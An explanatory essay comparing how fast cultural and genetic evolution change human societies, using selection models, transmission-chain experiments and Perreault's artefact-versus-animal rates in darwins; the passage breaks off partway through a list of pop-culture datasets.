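# Cultural and genetic evolution compared: how fast each changes human societies, and which matters for the near future

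## The two kinds of inheritance and what it means to compare them

Human societies change through two kinds of inheritance. People receive genes from their parents, and they learn techniques, beliefs, norms and institutions from one another. Genetic evolution is change over time in how common different gene variants are in a population. Cultural evolution is change over time in what people learn from other people. Some authors call cultural evolution "memetic evolution" (e.g. Joslyn and Turchin, *Memetic Evolution*, 1993). Both processes run at once in every society, and each affects the other.

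Culture can change far faster than genes. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich compare two cases. Boyd's father grew up in a small town in upstate New York without telephones, cars or electric light, and within three generations of the family, his grandchildren were carrying powerful computers in their pockets. The gene variant that lets northern Europeans digest milk sugar as adults took something like 5,000 years, or about two hundred generations, to become moderately common, even though it shows one of the strongest marks of selection in the human genome.

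### Genetic inheritance

A gene variant is one of several versions of the same stretch of DNA. A child gets half its DNA from each parent at conception, and what the child later learns or practises does not change that DNA. So a variant has few ways to become more common. Newcomers may bring it into a population, or it may help its carriers leave more surviving children than other people do, which is natural selection. Biologists express that advantage as a selection coefficient, s. A variant with s = 0.01 gives its carriers a 1% reproductive advantage in each generation. Selection that pushes a variant or a trait steadily one way is called directional selection.

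A variant can also spread by luck, which biologists call drift. Boyd and colleagues describe a variant on the Micronesian island of Pingelap that severely impairs eyesight, especially in bright sun. It has spread to roughly 30% of the population even though it helped nobody, because a chiefly family that happened to carry it survived the aftermath of a typhoon in the 1700s thanks to their rank.

All of this happens once per generation. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* puts the generation time of humans and great apes at 19 to 29 years, with a median of about 25. For present-day hunter-gatherers, *X-Linked MTMR8 Diversity and Evolutionary History of Sub-Saharan Populations* uses estimates of about 32 years for men and 26 for women. At 25 to 30 years per generation, any trait goes through three or four rounds of selection in a century.

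Most traits that interest social scientists depend on the environment and on many genetic variants, each with a small effect. People therefore differ by degrees, and the usual measure of that spread is the standard deviation (SD). If women's heights have an SD of 6 cm, about two thirds of women are within 6 cm of the average. Expressing changes in SDs lets researchers compare a change in height with a change in, for example, test results. To track genetic influences on such a trait, they compute a polygenic score, which adds up many variants, each weighted by its statistical association with the trait in people living today. A score for someone who died 4,000 years ago therefore rests on the assumption that the variants had similar effects then.

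Heritability (h²) is the share of the differences in a trait, within one population at one time, that is due to genetic differences. According to *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, the term dates from the 1930s and came from farming, where breeders wanted to know how far milk yield or seed production would respond if they chose which animals or plants reproduced. The breeder's equation gives the answer:

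R = h²S

Here S, the selection differential, is the parents' average trait value, weighted by their number of children, minus the average of their whole generation. R is the resulting genetic change in the next generation. If parents are on average 0.1 SD taller than their generation and heritability is 0.8, their children's generation will be 0.08 SD taller for genetic reasons.

### Cultural inheritance

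*Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2024) defines culture as any information that people acquire socially, through imitation, language or teaching. This includes skills and institutional rules as well as beliefs. Culture spreads by more routes than genes do. People learn from their parents (vertical transmission), from other members of the older generation (oblique transmission) and from their own generation (horizontal transmission). A teacher or broadcaster can reach thousands of unrelated people. People also keep learning and changing their minds throughout their lives, so culture can change before the next generation grows up.

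People can also improve a thing before they pass it on. The axes that Europeans traded into North America in the 17th century had a light, rounded back end, which made them poor hammers and hard to swing accurately. Boyd and colleagues describe how American blacksmiths gave the axe head a heavier, flat back over the following century. Researchers call it guided variation when people make useful changes to what they have learned and others then learn the changed version. Genetic evolution has no counterpart, because mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful.

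People are selective, too, about whom and what they copy. They may compare the options and adopt the one that works best. They may copy successful or prestigious people, which is easier than working out why those people succeeded but means copying irrelevant habits along with useful ones. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* reports fieldwork in Fiji by Joseph Henrich and James Broesch, who found that people with a reputation for growing yams were also more likely to be asked about fishing. And people conform, in the technical sense that they adopt the majority's behaviour more often than its share of the population alone would predict. Conformity slows change within a group and keeps neighbouring groups different.

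### From memes to populations of ideas

Darwin thought that words compete and that the shorter, easier ones win. Richard Dawkins gave this idea its best-known modern form in 1976, when he proposed the meme, a unit of culture that is copied from person to person as a gene passes from parent to child. His examples included tunes, catch-phrases and ways of making pots. The word became popular with the public, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) observes that the research programme mostly did not catch on.

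The mathematical approach did last. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman in 1981, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in 1985, adapted biologists' equations for gene frequencies to describe learning. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, stress that these models left out the genetic assumptions that fail for culture. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman worked out the consequences of learning from non-parents and from mass media. Boyd and Richerson added conformity, prestige and guided variation, as well as gene–culture coevolution, in which cultural change alters natural selection on genes while genes influence what culture people adopt. The standard example is the ability to digest milk as an adult, which is an advantage only where people have learned to keep dairy animals.

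The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks the comparison with genes fails because culture can spread without being copied. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argues that two cultural items can be nearly identical, and one can have caused the other, without the kind of inheritance that memes require. Suppose a guest eats a slice of Victoria sponge and later bakes a similar cake. The guest never saw the recipe and so did not copy it, but either worked one out or used one they already knew. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (2014), Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber add the case of a student who takes notes from a lecturer with bad spelling. The student corrects a misspelled word that a copying machine would reproduce.

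Sperber argues that traditions last because people's minds reconstruct them in similar ways. People rarely retell Cinderella word for word, but most versions keep the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother, perhaps because they are easy to remember. Sperber calls such stable end points attractors.

Inaccurate copying is a serious problem for memes in Dawkins's strict sense, but much less of one for the idea that culture evolves. A 1998 model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd shows that a population can keep its traditions even when individuals copy badly, because conformity cancels much of the individual error. If most people in a village do a thing one way, a learner who follows the majority will probably end up doing it that way despite misreading some neighbours. Acerbi and Mesoudi regard faithful copying and reconstruction as two ends of a scale, with babies' names near the copying end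 and folk tales near the reconstruction end, and leave it to experiments to place each tradition. Sperber's side accepts most of this. Claidière and colleagues also treat culture as a population of items whose frequencies at one moment depend largely on their frequencies earlier, which is all that "evolution" has to mean here.

The objection still matters for anyone who compares the two processes, and an equation due to the population geneticist George Price makes clear why. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, applies it to songs:

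w̄ Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

The trait z is the complexity of a person's songs, and w is the number of learners that person influences (for genes, the number of children). The left side is the change in average complexity from one generation to the next, multiplied by the average of w. The covariance on the right measures selection. It is nonzero if singers of complex songs attract more or fewer learners than other singers do. The last term is the average difference in complexity between what learners sing and what they heard, weighted by the influence of the singer they learned from. This term is about zero for genes, because DNA copying is faithful and mutation has no consistent direction, but usually not for culture, because learners forget, simplify and improve songs.

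Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner drawing on five older singers. In one run, learners preferred simple songs and reproduced them accurately. In another, they chose their teachers at random but forgot the surprising parts of songs and replaced them with something obvious. In a third, they preferred virtuosos with complicated songs but still forgot the surprising parts. Average complexity fell in every run, and along nearly the same curve, even though selection favoured complexity in the third. A steady genetic trend too large for chance is good evidence of selection if migration and a changing environment can be ruled out, but a similar cultural trend is not, because errors in learning can also produce it. Nettle concludes that "inheritance" is only a metaphor when applied to culture. That may be right, but it doesn't prevent a comparison of speeds and effects,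 provided nobody assumes that the two processes produce trends in the same way.

### Three questions that often get mixed up

Disputes over whether genes or culture matter more tend to confuse three questions that can have different answers: which process is faster, which explains more of the observed change, and which determines the long-run outcome.

Speed is the easiest comparison to settle. Mesoudi notes that powered flight went from the Wright brothers to the Moon in 66 years, under three generations, and culture also changes faster on average in archaeological measurements. But "faster" describes what culture can do, and particular changes can still be slow. The improved axe, a modest change to a simple tool, took a century to appear and spread.

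How much of an observed change is cultural and how much is genetic can only be worked out for a specific trait, place and period. A fast process can add up to very little if its changes keep reversing. Hemlines, for example, may be back where they began after a hundred years of rapid change. A slow process that always pushes the same way can add up to a great deal over 5,000 years but almost nothing over 50. The change in adult milk digestion in Europe is mostly genetic, though it has a cultural cause. For changes in literacy, it would be hard to find any genetic share.

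The long run is harder to judge because it depends on what happens when the two processes favour opposite outcomes. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman studied the fall in Italian family size from about five children to about two. Natural selection cannot have favoured the change, since Italian women could surely have raised more than two healthy children. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy edition, they argued that if daughters had learned family size only from their mothers, the daughters of large families would have outnumbered the rest and kept large families common. Small families could become common because women also learned from peers and from other women of their mothers' age. Even then, the preference for small families could spread only if women were ready to adopt it while few people around them held it, rather than simply following the local majority.

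So in that case cultural change outweighed differences in reproduction over a few generations. It may not do so over twenty. People who resist the small-family norm leave more descendants, and if their children inherit that resistance, through genes or upbringing, it should become more common. Ways of life can also spread at one another's expense through growth, conquest, imitation or collapse, which researchers call selection between cultures. Evidence that culture changes faster does not establish whether it would still outweigh reproduction after twenty generations, and evidence that differences in family size are partly genetic does not show how soon the genetic part will have a visible effect.

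### Why heritability does not explain change: the case of height

A high heritability does not show that genes caused a change over time, although reading it that way is the most common mistake in this area. Twin studies put the heritability of height at around 80%, which means that genetic differences account for around 80% of the variation in height between people in the population studied. *From observational to dynamic genetics* explains that this does not mean 80% of one person's height comes from genes and 20% from diet. If every child in that population ate better and grew 10 cm taller as a result, the differences between them would stay the same and heritability would still be 80%, but genes would have contributed nothing to the gain.

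Something close to this has happened. *A century of trends in adult human height* (Bentham 2016) pooled 1,472 studies covering more than 18.6 million people. South Korean women born in 1996 were 20.2 cm taller than those born in 1896, and Iranian men gained 16.5 cm. *Genetic and environmental influences on adult human height across birth cohorts* (Jelenkovic, Hur and colleagues 2016) analysed 143,390 pairs of twins born between 1886 and 1994 and found no clear trend in heritability, which ranged from 0.69 to 0.84 in men and from 0.53 to 0.78 in women. The men's average height rose from 171.6 cm for those born before 1910 to 179.9 cm for those born in the 1970s.

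The breeder's equation shows that selection is a very poor explanation for the Korean figure. A century is about four generations, so genetic change would have had to add 5 cm in each. At a heritability of 0.8, the parents in every generation would have had to be more than 6 cm taller than their generation's average. Given the spread of heights that Jelenkovic and colleagues report for East Asian women, an SD of about 5.5 cm, selection would be roughly that strong if the shortest 70% of each generation, men and women alike, had no children, and nothing like that happened.

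However, cultural evolution may not account for the whole gain, because height itself isn't learned. Bentham lists its causes as growth in the womb, and nutrition and infection during childhood and adolescence. Farming methods, sanitation and medicine, which people learn from one another, affect all of these, but wars and harvests do too. Culture therefore affects height indirectly, and gains in height can reverse much faster than a genetic change could. In some countries of sub-Saharan Africa, average adult height has fallen by around 5 cm from its peak among people born since the early 1960s.

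## Models and laboratory tests of how fast genes and culture can spread

### How long a favoured gene variant takes

Selection could not have made South Koreans 20 cm taller in a century. A short calculation for a single gene variant shows how much time selection needs when it does act. Let p be the variant's frequency, and suppose each copy raises its carrier's number of surviving children by a proportion s. In every generation the variant's copies multiply by 1 + s relative to the alternatives, so its odds, p/(1 − p), multiply by 1 + s too:

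p′/(1 − p′) = (1 + s) × p/(1 − p)

For small s, the natural logarithm of the odds therefore rises by about s per generation. At a frequency of 1% the odds are 1 to 99, and at 99% they are 99 to 1. Going from one to the other means multiplying the odds by 99 × 99 = 9,801, whose logarithm is about 9.2. The time needed is therefore

t ≈ 9.2/s generations

A gene variant with a 1% selective advantage (s = 0.01) takes about 920 generations to rise from 1% to 99% of a population, or about 26,000 years at 28 years per generation. With s = 0.05, which is strong compared with estimates from ancient DNA, the same rise takes about 184 generations, or a little over 5,000 years. In a single century, a variant with a 1% advantage that starts at 50% rises only to 50.9%.

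The formula assumes that the advantage stays constant, that each copy of the variant adds the same benefit and that no newcomers join the population. A recessive variant, which helps only people who inherit it from both parents, spreads far more slowly at first, because at a frequency of 1% only one person in 10,000 has two copies. If those people have a 1% advantage, the variant needs about 10,800 generations to spread. The formula also leaves out the earliest stage, when a new mutation is most likely to disappear. The mutation begins in one person, who may have no children, and J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a variant with a small advantage s survives with a probability of only about 2s, or 2% for s = 0.01.

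Traits such as height can change sooner, because selection acts on thousands of variants that are already common, and small shifts in their frequencies add up. The breeder's equation, R = h²S, predicts the change per generation (R) from heritability (h²) and the selection differential (S). If S is 0.05 SD and heritability is 0.4, the genetic change is 0.02 SD per generation. At that rate, the trait would move about 0.07 SD in a century and a full SD in 50 generations, or about 1,400 years.

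Human populations often break the equation's assumptions:

- Heritability has to count only the effects of variants that add up, because parents do not pass on their particular combinations of variants intact.
- Parents and children have to resemble each other through genes alone. If children also learn the trait at home, a heritability estimated from family resemblance will be too high.
- The trait, or the genes behind it, has to be what makes family sizes differ. If wealth makes people taller through better food and also lets them raise more children, S is positive but variants for tallness do not spread.
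- For a forecast over many generations, h² and S have to stay roughly constant, and both can change when living conditions do.

### The same curve for culture

The arithmetic works equally well for a habit if p is the share of people who have it. Suppose children learn a habit only from their mothers, and mothers who have it raise 10% more children. Its odds grow by 10% per generation, and it needs about 92 generations, or 2,600 years, to go from 1% to 99%. Now suppose people pick up a habit from friends and colleagues, and its odds grow by 20% a year. It needs about 46 years. (The shortcut 9.2/s is a little off at such high rates. Exact compounding gives 96 generations and 50 years.)

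The habit learned from peers spreads about 56 times faster. Its higher growth rate accounts for a factor of 2, and the remaining factor of 28 arises because people can learn from their peers every year instead of once a generation. So most of the difference comes from learning outside the family. A habit that passes only from parent to child spreads over generations, like a gene variant with the same advantage.

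A habit passed from parents to children may fail to spread even if it leads to larger families, because children can abandon what their parents taught them but not their genes. If mothers with the habit have 10% more children, but more than about 9% of those children drop it and no outsiders take it up, the habit becomes less common. This condition matters a great deal for projections that treat family size as inherited.

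Learning from teachers and elders falls in between. There may be only one round of it per generation, but family size does not limit how much a habit can spread in each round. If a habit's odds double each generation this way, it needs about 13 generations. The curve understates how fast culture can spread through compulsory schooling and broadcasting, where a single source can reach nearly everyone at once. The figure of 20% a year is also an assumption. Real habits may spread much faster or slower, and most new ones probably don't spread at all.

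### What slows culture down

Conformity is the best-studied brake. An online course page titled *Cultural Evolution* gives an approximate equation for its effect:

p′ = p + D × p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

D measures how strongly people tend to follow the majority. The last bracket is negative when p is below one half, so conformity makes minority habits rarer and majority habits more common. Only an exact 50/50 split stays unchanged, and any deviation from it grows.

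Suppose this effect is added to the habit that grows by 20% a year. If D is 0.1 per year, the habit takes about 54 years to spread instead of 46. If D is 0.3, it never starts to spread, because it would have to reach about a sixth of the population before its appeal outweighed the pull of the majority. Once more than half the population has the habit, conformity speeds its spread. Strong conformity should therefore produce long periods without change, followed by a quick switch if something pushes a new habit over the threshold.

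Henrich and Boyd, in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, think natural selection probably produced the tendency to copy the most common behaviour, since doing so is a sensible policy for someone who may live in any of several environments. They also use this tendency to explain why genetically similar people in similar surroundings can behave so differently. Two villages that start with slightly different mixes of behaviour can each settle on their own custom and keep it.

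Punishment works in much the same way. When people penalise anyone who breaks a norm, an alternative can spread only if its benefit exceeds the penalty, which is heaviest when few people deviate. Boyd and Richerson showed in a 1992 model that if people also punish those who fail to punish, almost any behaviour can persist, even behaviour that benefits nobody.

A new practice may also depend on other things that have not changed yet. Medieval shipbuilders in the Baltic replaced the enormous steering oars at the sides of large ships with a rudder hinged to the stern. Boyd and colleagues report that when the idea reached the Mediterranean in the 14th century, the rounded sterns of ships there left the new rudder in turbulent water, making the ships hard to steer. Over the next few centuries, builders added masts so that sails could help with steering, straightened the sternpost and streamlined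 the hull. Any shipwright could have copied the rudder itself in a season, but the whole development took more than 500 years.

Institutions can be harder still, because nobody can redesign them alone. Richerson and Boyd (2000), in *Evolution*, point to the former socialist countries, which tried to adopt market economies in the 1990s with help from Western advisers. Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic managed fairly smoothly, while Russia's transition was slow and painful. They conclude that it was naive to treat democracy, economic theory and technology as a package that any society could import. The comparison shows that similar advice can produce change at very different speeds, but it doesn't isolate the cause, since these countries differed in many ways.

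### What speeds culture up

People mostly improve things by tinkering, although guided improvement is the most obvious way to speed up cultural change. Boyd and colleagues explain why with the example of a bow, whose performance depends on its length, width, taper, curvature and materials. Very small changes to a reasonably good bow help about half the time, even if chosen at random, while large changes nearly always make it worse. Someone starting from nothing could take a lifetime to arrive at a mediocre bow, but someone who copies a good bow can spend that time improving it further. Copying can also produce something new without invention. An Inuit hunter might copy the shape of his bow from the best bow-maker in his own community and the way of plaiting its sinew from the best hunter in the next one.

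More people also means more inventors and more people who remember what others invented. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, built a model in which each of N people has the same small chance, P_lucky, of making a major invention in each period. A population can also forget an invention, with a probability of P_loss/N per period, so larger populations forget less. New inventions then balance losses when the number of major inventions is

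n* = N² × P_lucky/P_loss

In the model, doubling the population quadruples the number of major inventions it can keep. This result comes from the assumption that losses fall in proportion to population size, and Kolodny and colleagues acknowledge that such relationships depend on the model's details. Researchers also disagree about whether toolkit size in real societies is related to population size at all.

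In the model, inventions can change the rate of further invention. Each major invention makes a set of smaller ones useful, and people can combine it with tools they already have. A few inventions have larger effects, such as a better way of growing food, which increases N, or writing, which reduces P_loss. In the simulations, a food-growing invention multiplies the population by 1.2 to 1.6, which according to the formula raises n* by 44% to 156%. The simulations therefore produce long plateaus and sudden bursts, even though the environment and people's mental abilities stay the same. The archaeologist Richard Klein has attributed a burst of new behaviour about 50,000 years ago to an improvement in human cognition. That may have happened, but the model shows that a burst alone is not evidence of genetic change.

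Losses can be abrupt too, because when the population in the model forgets a major invention, it also loses the smaller tools that depended on it.

### An experiment: improving a wheel without understanding it

Experimenters can watch culture accumulate by arranging people in a transmission chain, in which each person learns from the one before. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) used one to test whether a technology can improve while its makers' understanding of it does not.

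The 140 participants, with an average age of about 20, came from universities in Lille, France. They had to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes and no rim, and each spoke carried a weight that participants could set at any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. Two things determine the wheel's speed. It spins up more easily if the weights are close to the axle, but it gets a better start if the weights at the top and on the right are further out than the others, so the fastest wheel is a compromise between the two.

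The basic version had 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw their predecessor's last two arrangements and their speeds. Participants earned money for their own wheels and for their successor's first two. Afterwards, each person looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference.

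The wheel's average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first people in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth, cutting the descent time from roughly 29 seconds to 25. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres per hour, so the chains closed some 70% of the gap between the first people's average and the maximum. Understanding did not improve. The average score was 4.60 out of 10 for the first people and 4.47 for the fifth, compared with about 3.3 for guessing.

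In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory of up to 340 characters for the next person. This made no clear difference to the speed of the wheels, and little to overall understanding. Of the 56 people who received a theory, only 6 got one that covered both principles, while 32 got one that covered a single principle and 18 got something irrelevant. Teaching seems to have narrowed the search, since people who inherited a theory about one principle mostly tried wheels that fitted it. They understood that principle better than people without a theory did, but understood the other one worse.

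The experiment is good evidence that people can improve a device without understanding it better, but weaker evidence about how fast such improvements happen. A "generation" lasted about 20 minutes, so nobody can convert the result into years, and participants got an exact score after every attempt, which farmers and lawmakers do not. Derex and colleagues also didn't give anyone 25 attempts alone, so the study can't show that five people in a chain do better than one person with the same number of tries.

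It also could not test whether good wheel-builders attract more followers, because every participant had exactly one successor. Nettle points out that transmission chains in general show how people alter what they learn, but not how they choose whom to learn from. He describes an experiment in which Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas measured choice and alteration separately. They recorded which stories people chose to read and how people changed a story when they retold it, and found that both favoured disgusting content.

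Culture can change quickly as it passes along a chain of learners without improving. Boyd and colleagues describe an experiment by Thomas Griffiths and others in which participants studied 50 pairs of numbers, then tried to give the second number of each pair when shown the first. Their answers became the training material for the next person. Some chains began with points on a curve and others with random points, but by the fifth person all of them had settled on a rising straight line. They stayed there because the line matched what people already expected.

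### Do genes keep culture in check?

Human expectations and preferences are partly genetic. The biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote in 1978 that genes hold culture on a leash, meaning that they limit how far it can stray from what natural selection favours. He and Charles Lumsden explained the mechanism in a later book, *Promethean Fire*, quoted in the New York Review of Books. Human minds tend to develop in certain ways, which they call epigenetic rules, and these influence which customs people adopt. In their account, people whose rules lead them to useful customs survive and reproduce better, so the genes behind those rules spread.

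Richerson and Boyd call the general form of this reasoning the "argument from natural origins". The capacity for culture evolved by natural selection, so it should generally lead people to do what helps them reproduce. Many critics of Wilson replied that biological limits on culture are too weak to matter.

The Price equation, which splits a change in a population's average into a selection part and a transmission part, is a useful way to see what each side needs to be true. Nettle applies it to a trait g, which is how far a person behaves in ways that lead to many surviving children:

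w̄ Δḡ = β(w, g) var(g) + E_w(Δg)

As with the songs, w is the number of learners a person influences. The coefficient β is positive if people who behave in ways that maximise their number of children influence more learners, and negative if they influence fewer. The variance, var(g), measures the differences between people that selection can act on. The last term is the transmission part.

If β is negative, cultural selection makes behaviour worse for reproduction. Boyd and Richerson have argued since the 1980s that this can easily happen, because people without children can still be imitated. Culture may then favour whatever helps people reach influential positions, even if they have fewer children as a result.

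A habit that reduces fertility can still spread if the people who have it are likely enough to become teachers. Suppose young people learn a fifth of the time from teachers and otherwise from their parents, and a habit of long study reduces a person's number of children by 20%. If people learned only from parents, the habit would disappear. With teachers, and while the habit is rare, each carrier passes it on at a relative rate of 0.8 × 0.8 through the family, plus 0.2 × m through teaching, where m is how many times as likely as others a carrier is to become a teacher. The habit spreads if the total exceeds 1, which happens when m is more than 1.8. That doesn't seem a demanding condition for a habit of study.

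Wilson's side can appeal to the transmission term. If people easily like some behaviours and are repelled by others because those reactions helped their ancestors to reproduce, learners will keep adjusting what they learn towards reproductive success. Nettle points out that this credits culture with an effect that genetic selection produced earlier, when it shaped the mind. The adjustment may also fail to increase reproduction today, because a taste that led to more children 20,000 years ago may not do so in a city with contraception.

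El Mouden, André and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, use the Price equation to combine the two positions. They accept that cultural selection favours traits that attract learners, regardless of how those traits affect the number of children people have. But whenever such traits reduce reproduction, people who are less susceptible to them leave more descendants, and selection on genes will reshape how people learn. Genes and culture then evolve against each other, somewhat like a host and a parasite. Cultural norms can also drive genetic change. Richerson and Boyd suggest that groups with cooperative norms may have shunned violent or selfish people, who then found it harder to get mates, and that this changed human temperament over many generations.

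How tightly genes constrain culture seems to vary from one behaviour to another. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers 1988) shows why with an imaginary species whose environment switches at random between two states, each of which favours a different behaviour. Some individuals work out the right behaviour for themselves, which takes effort. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which takes less effort but may give them an outdated behaviour. Copiers do well while they are rare, because nearly everyone they copy has checked the environment. If everybody copied, nobody would check, and the copied behaviour would become useless. Selection therefore increases copying until both kinds do equally well. At that point the species is no better off than it was before copying evolved, so natural selection can produce culture that brings no average benefit.

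Rogers then calculates the correlation, r, between what individuals do and what would be best for reproduction:

r = (1 − c)/((1 − u)(1 − k))

Learning on one's own uses up a share c of the benefit of behaving correctly, and copying uses up a share k (Rogers writes s). In each generation there is a chance u that something disturbs the environment, after which either state is equally likely. Suppose that working out which foods to gather uses up 20% of the benefit, copying uses up none, and u is 0.1. Then r is 0.89, and a theory that ignored culture would explain r², or 79%, of the variation in behaviour. If working out a hunting technique uses up 90% of the benefit and u is 0.05, r is 0.11 and the same theory would explain about 1%.

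These figures are only illustrations, but Rogers draws the contrast himself. He notes that simple evolutionary models predicted which foods Aché foragers in Paraguay would go after, but he expected such models to fail for hunting techniques, which are much easier to copy than to invent.

In the model, nobody prefers successful teachers or improves on what they copy, and the payoff of a behaviour does not depend on what others do, so Rogers thought it a poor guide to social behaviour. Boyd and colleagues list three changes that allow culture to raise average fitness. Individuals may live among relatives, who benefit from what they find out. They may copy only when learning alone would take a lot of effort or be unreliable. Or they may pass on improvements, as the students in Lille did. Each change depends on particular circumstances, so none shows that culture must serve reproduction.

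The dispute therefore depends on a few assumptions: how much people learn from non-parents, whether influential people have more or fewer children than average, how well inherited preferences fit present conditions, and how hard it is to learn things alone. The length of time also matters. Suppose everyone has adopted a habit that reduces their number of children by a fifth, and a gene variant makes its carriers 10% less likely to adopt it. Carriers then have 0.82 times the usual number of children, against 0.80 for everyone else. This gives s = 0.025, so the variant takes about 370 generations, or 10,000 years, to go from 1% to 99%.

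The breeder's equation implies that a disposition that depends on many genetic variants could shift noticeably in a few dozen generations. But a habit that people learn from their peers can come and go within one lifetime, and resistance to it may not protect against the next one. Selection can spread resistance widely only if the pressure on reproductive success lasts for many generations, or if a single disposition, such as a strong wish for children, protects people from many habits that reduce reproductive success.

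## Rates of change measured in artefacts, books, songs and animals

The models show how fast culture could spread at an assumed rate, such as 20% a year. To find out how fast it actually changes, researchers have measured dated objects and compared them with dated animals, which requires a unit that works for both arrowheads and beaks.

### Darwins and haldanes

The darwin is a unit of proportional change. A trait changes at one darwin if its average size grows or shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.72, in a million years:

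rate in darwins = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the start and the end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. Suppose the average length of arrowheads increases from 40 mm to 44 mm over 200 years. The natural logarithm of 44/40 is 0.0953, and 200 years is 0.0002 million years, so the rate is about 477 darwins. Beaks or houses whose average size grew by 10% in the same time would have the same rate.

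The haldane is a change of one SD per generation, usually calculated after converting sizes to logarithms. If the logarithms of the arrowheads' lengths have an SD of 0.1, the average length rose by 0.95 SD, or 0.12 haldanes over eight generations of 25 years. Haldanes suit genetics because the breeder's equation gives results in the same unit. They are less useful in archaeology because archaeologists often don't report SDs and it is unclear how long a generation of artefacts lasts. For these reasons, Perreault (2012) used darwins in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*.

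Measuring in darwins makes change look faster in traits that vary a lot to begin with. The SD of human height is only about 4% of the average, so a 10% increase in height would be a shift of about 2.5 SD, compared with 0.95 SD for the arrowheads. If artefacts generally vary more than bodies do, cultural change will look faster relative to biological change in darwins than in haldanes.

### Why measured rates fall as the interval lengthens

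Suppose a drought makes the average finch beak on an island 3% deeper in one year, and a wet year then reverses the change. Measuring the birds every year gives a rate of about 30,000 darwins in each of the two years, while measuring them only at the beginning and end gives a rate of zero. Longer intervals are likely to contain more reversals and so to give lower rates.

Reversals are only one reason that measured rates are lower over longer intervals. A beak has to crack seeds and an arrowhead has to fly, so their sizes tend to level off, while the time by which the change is divided keeps growing. Comparisons over millions of years also tend to be between whole genera or families of animals, which leaves out the changes within them.

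Measured rates of change tend to be higher over shorter intervals. Biologists already knew this about animals, and Perreault found it in artefacts too. Simply comparing average rates is therefore unreliable, since many of the animal rates come from fossils and cover far longer intervals than the artefact rates. Material culture also appears to change faster in recent periods than in remote ones. Perreault thinks this is at least partly because archaeologists can usually measure recent changes over shorter intervals. There may be a real acceleration as well, but showing it would require comparing intervals of the same length.

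### Artefacts and animal bodies

Perreault collected 573 rates of change from the archaeological literature, nearly all from North America. Each is the rate at which one dimension of a type of object changed, such as the length of a stone point, the thickness of a cooking pot's wall, the diameter of a clay pipe stem or the length of a longhouse. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of wild animals, some from living populations and some from fossils. He excluded laboratory populations and those that people had disturbed.

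The raw averages are 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals. To correct for the interval effect, Perreault plotted the logarithm of each rate against the logarithm of its interval and fitted a line to each group, allowing for the fact that some studies supplied many more rates than others. The lines give a typical rate for any interval. The figures for 100 years in this table are read off between his published ones:

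| Interval | Artefacts | Animal bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21,989 darwins (2.2% change) | 14,707 darwins (1.5% change) |
| 100 years | about 1,390 darwins (15%) | about 380 darwins (4%) |
| 1,000 years | 349 darwins (42%) | 61 darwins (6%) |

Culture's lead is modest over a year but large over a millennium, because artefacts seem to keep more of their changes over long periods than animals' bodies do. Artefacts still change back and forth a good deal. When the interval becomes 1,000 times longer, the typical change in an artefact (on the logarithmic scale) becomes only about 16 times larger, whereas a steady trend would make it 1,000 times larger and a random walk about 32 times. For animals, the typical change becomes only about 4 times larger.

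Perreault gives another possible reason for the widening gap, which is that animals can change size without any genetic change, for instance because they eat better. Such changes may account for part of the fast rates over short intervals. South Korean women's average height rose by 20 cm, roughly 14%, in a century. On this measure that would count as very rapid biological evolution, even though selection cannot explain it. If many of the short-term animal rates reflect non-genetic changes, genetic evolution is slower than the table suggests, and culture's true lead over a year is larger than 1.5 to 1.

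The artefact rates are biased in the other direction. If a site's pottery changes abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the potters changed their methods or different people moved in. Perreault used only sequences that each came from a single locality and that the original researchers regarded as continuous. He expects this left out some of the fastest cultural changes. The sample could also include a few cases where newcomers arrived unnoticed.

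Rates vary enormously around the typical values. The fastest artefact rate, for the length of iron and steel points in Saskatchewan, was 614,969 darwins, or an 85% change in one year. The animal rates ranged from 0.003 to about 298,000 darwins. Many traditions hardly change. Perreault mentions that Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, and that tiny stone blades stayed in use in northern Asia for more than 3,000 years.

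The animals in the short-interval data also reproduce much faster than people do. A species with one generation a year can go through 20 rounds of selection while humans go through one. Perreault therefore recalculated the rates as change per generation, counting 20 years of cultural change as one human generation and leaving out the fossils, whose generation times are uncertain. On his fitted lines, artefacts then changed about 35 times as fast as animals over one year and about 42 times as fast over 1,000 years. Using a human generation of 25 years would raise both factors by a quarter. The calculation also assumes that an animal with twice the generation time would evolve half as fast. Still, this comparison is more relevant to humans, who can't shorten their generations to keep pace with a changing climate.

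### Songs, novels, cars and medical papers

In 2020 Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues published a study that seems to contradict Perreault's. They found that modern culture changes about as fast as some wild animals do. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they analysed four collections:

- 17,094 songs that entered the US Billboard Hot 100 between 1960 and 2010
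- 2,210 models of fossil-fuel car sold in the United States between 1950 and 2010
- 2,203 novels from the United States, Ireland and England, dating from 1840 to 1890
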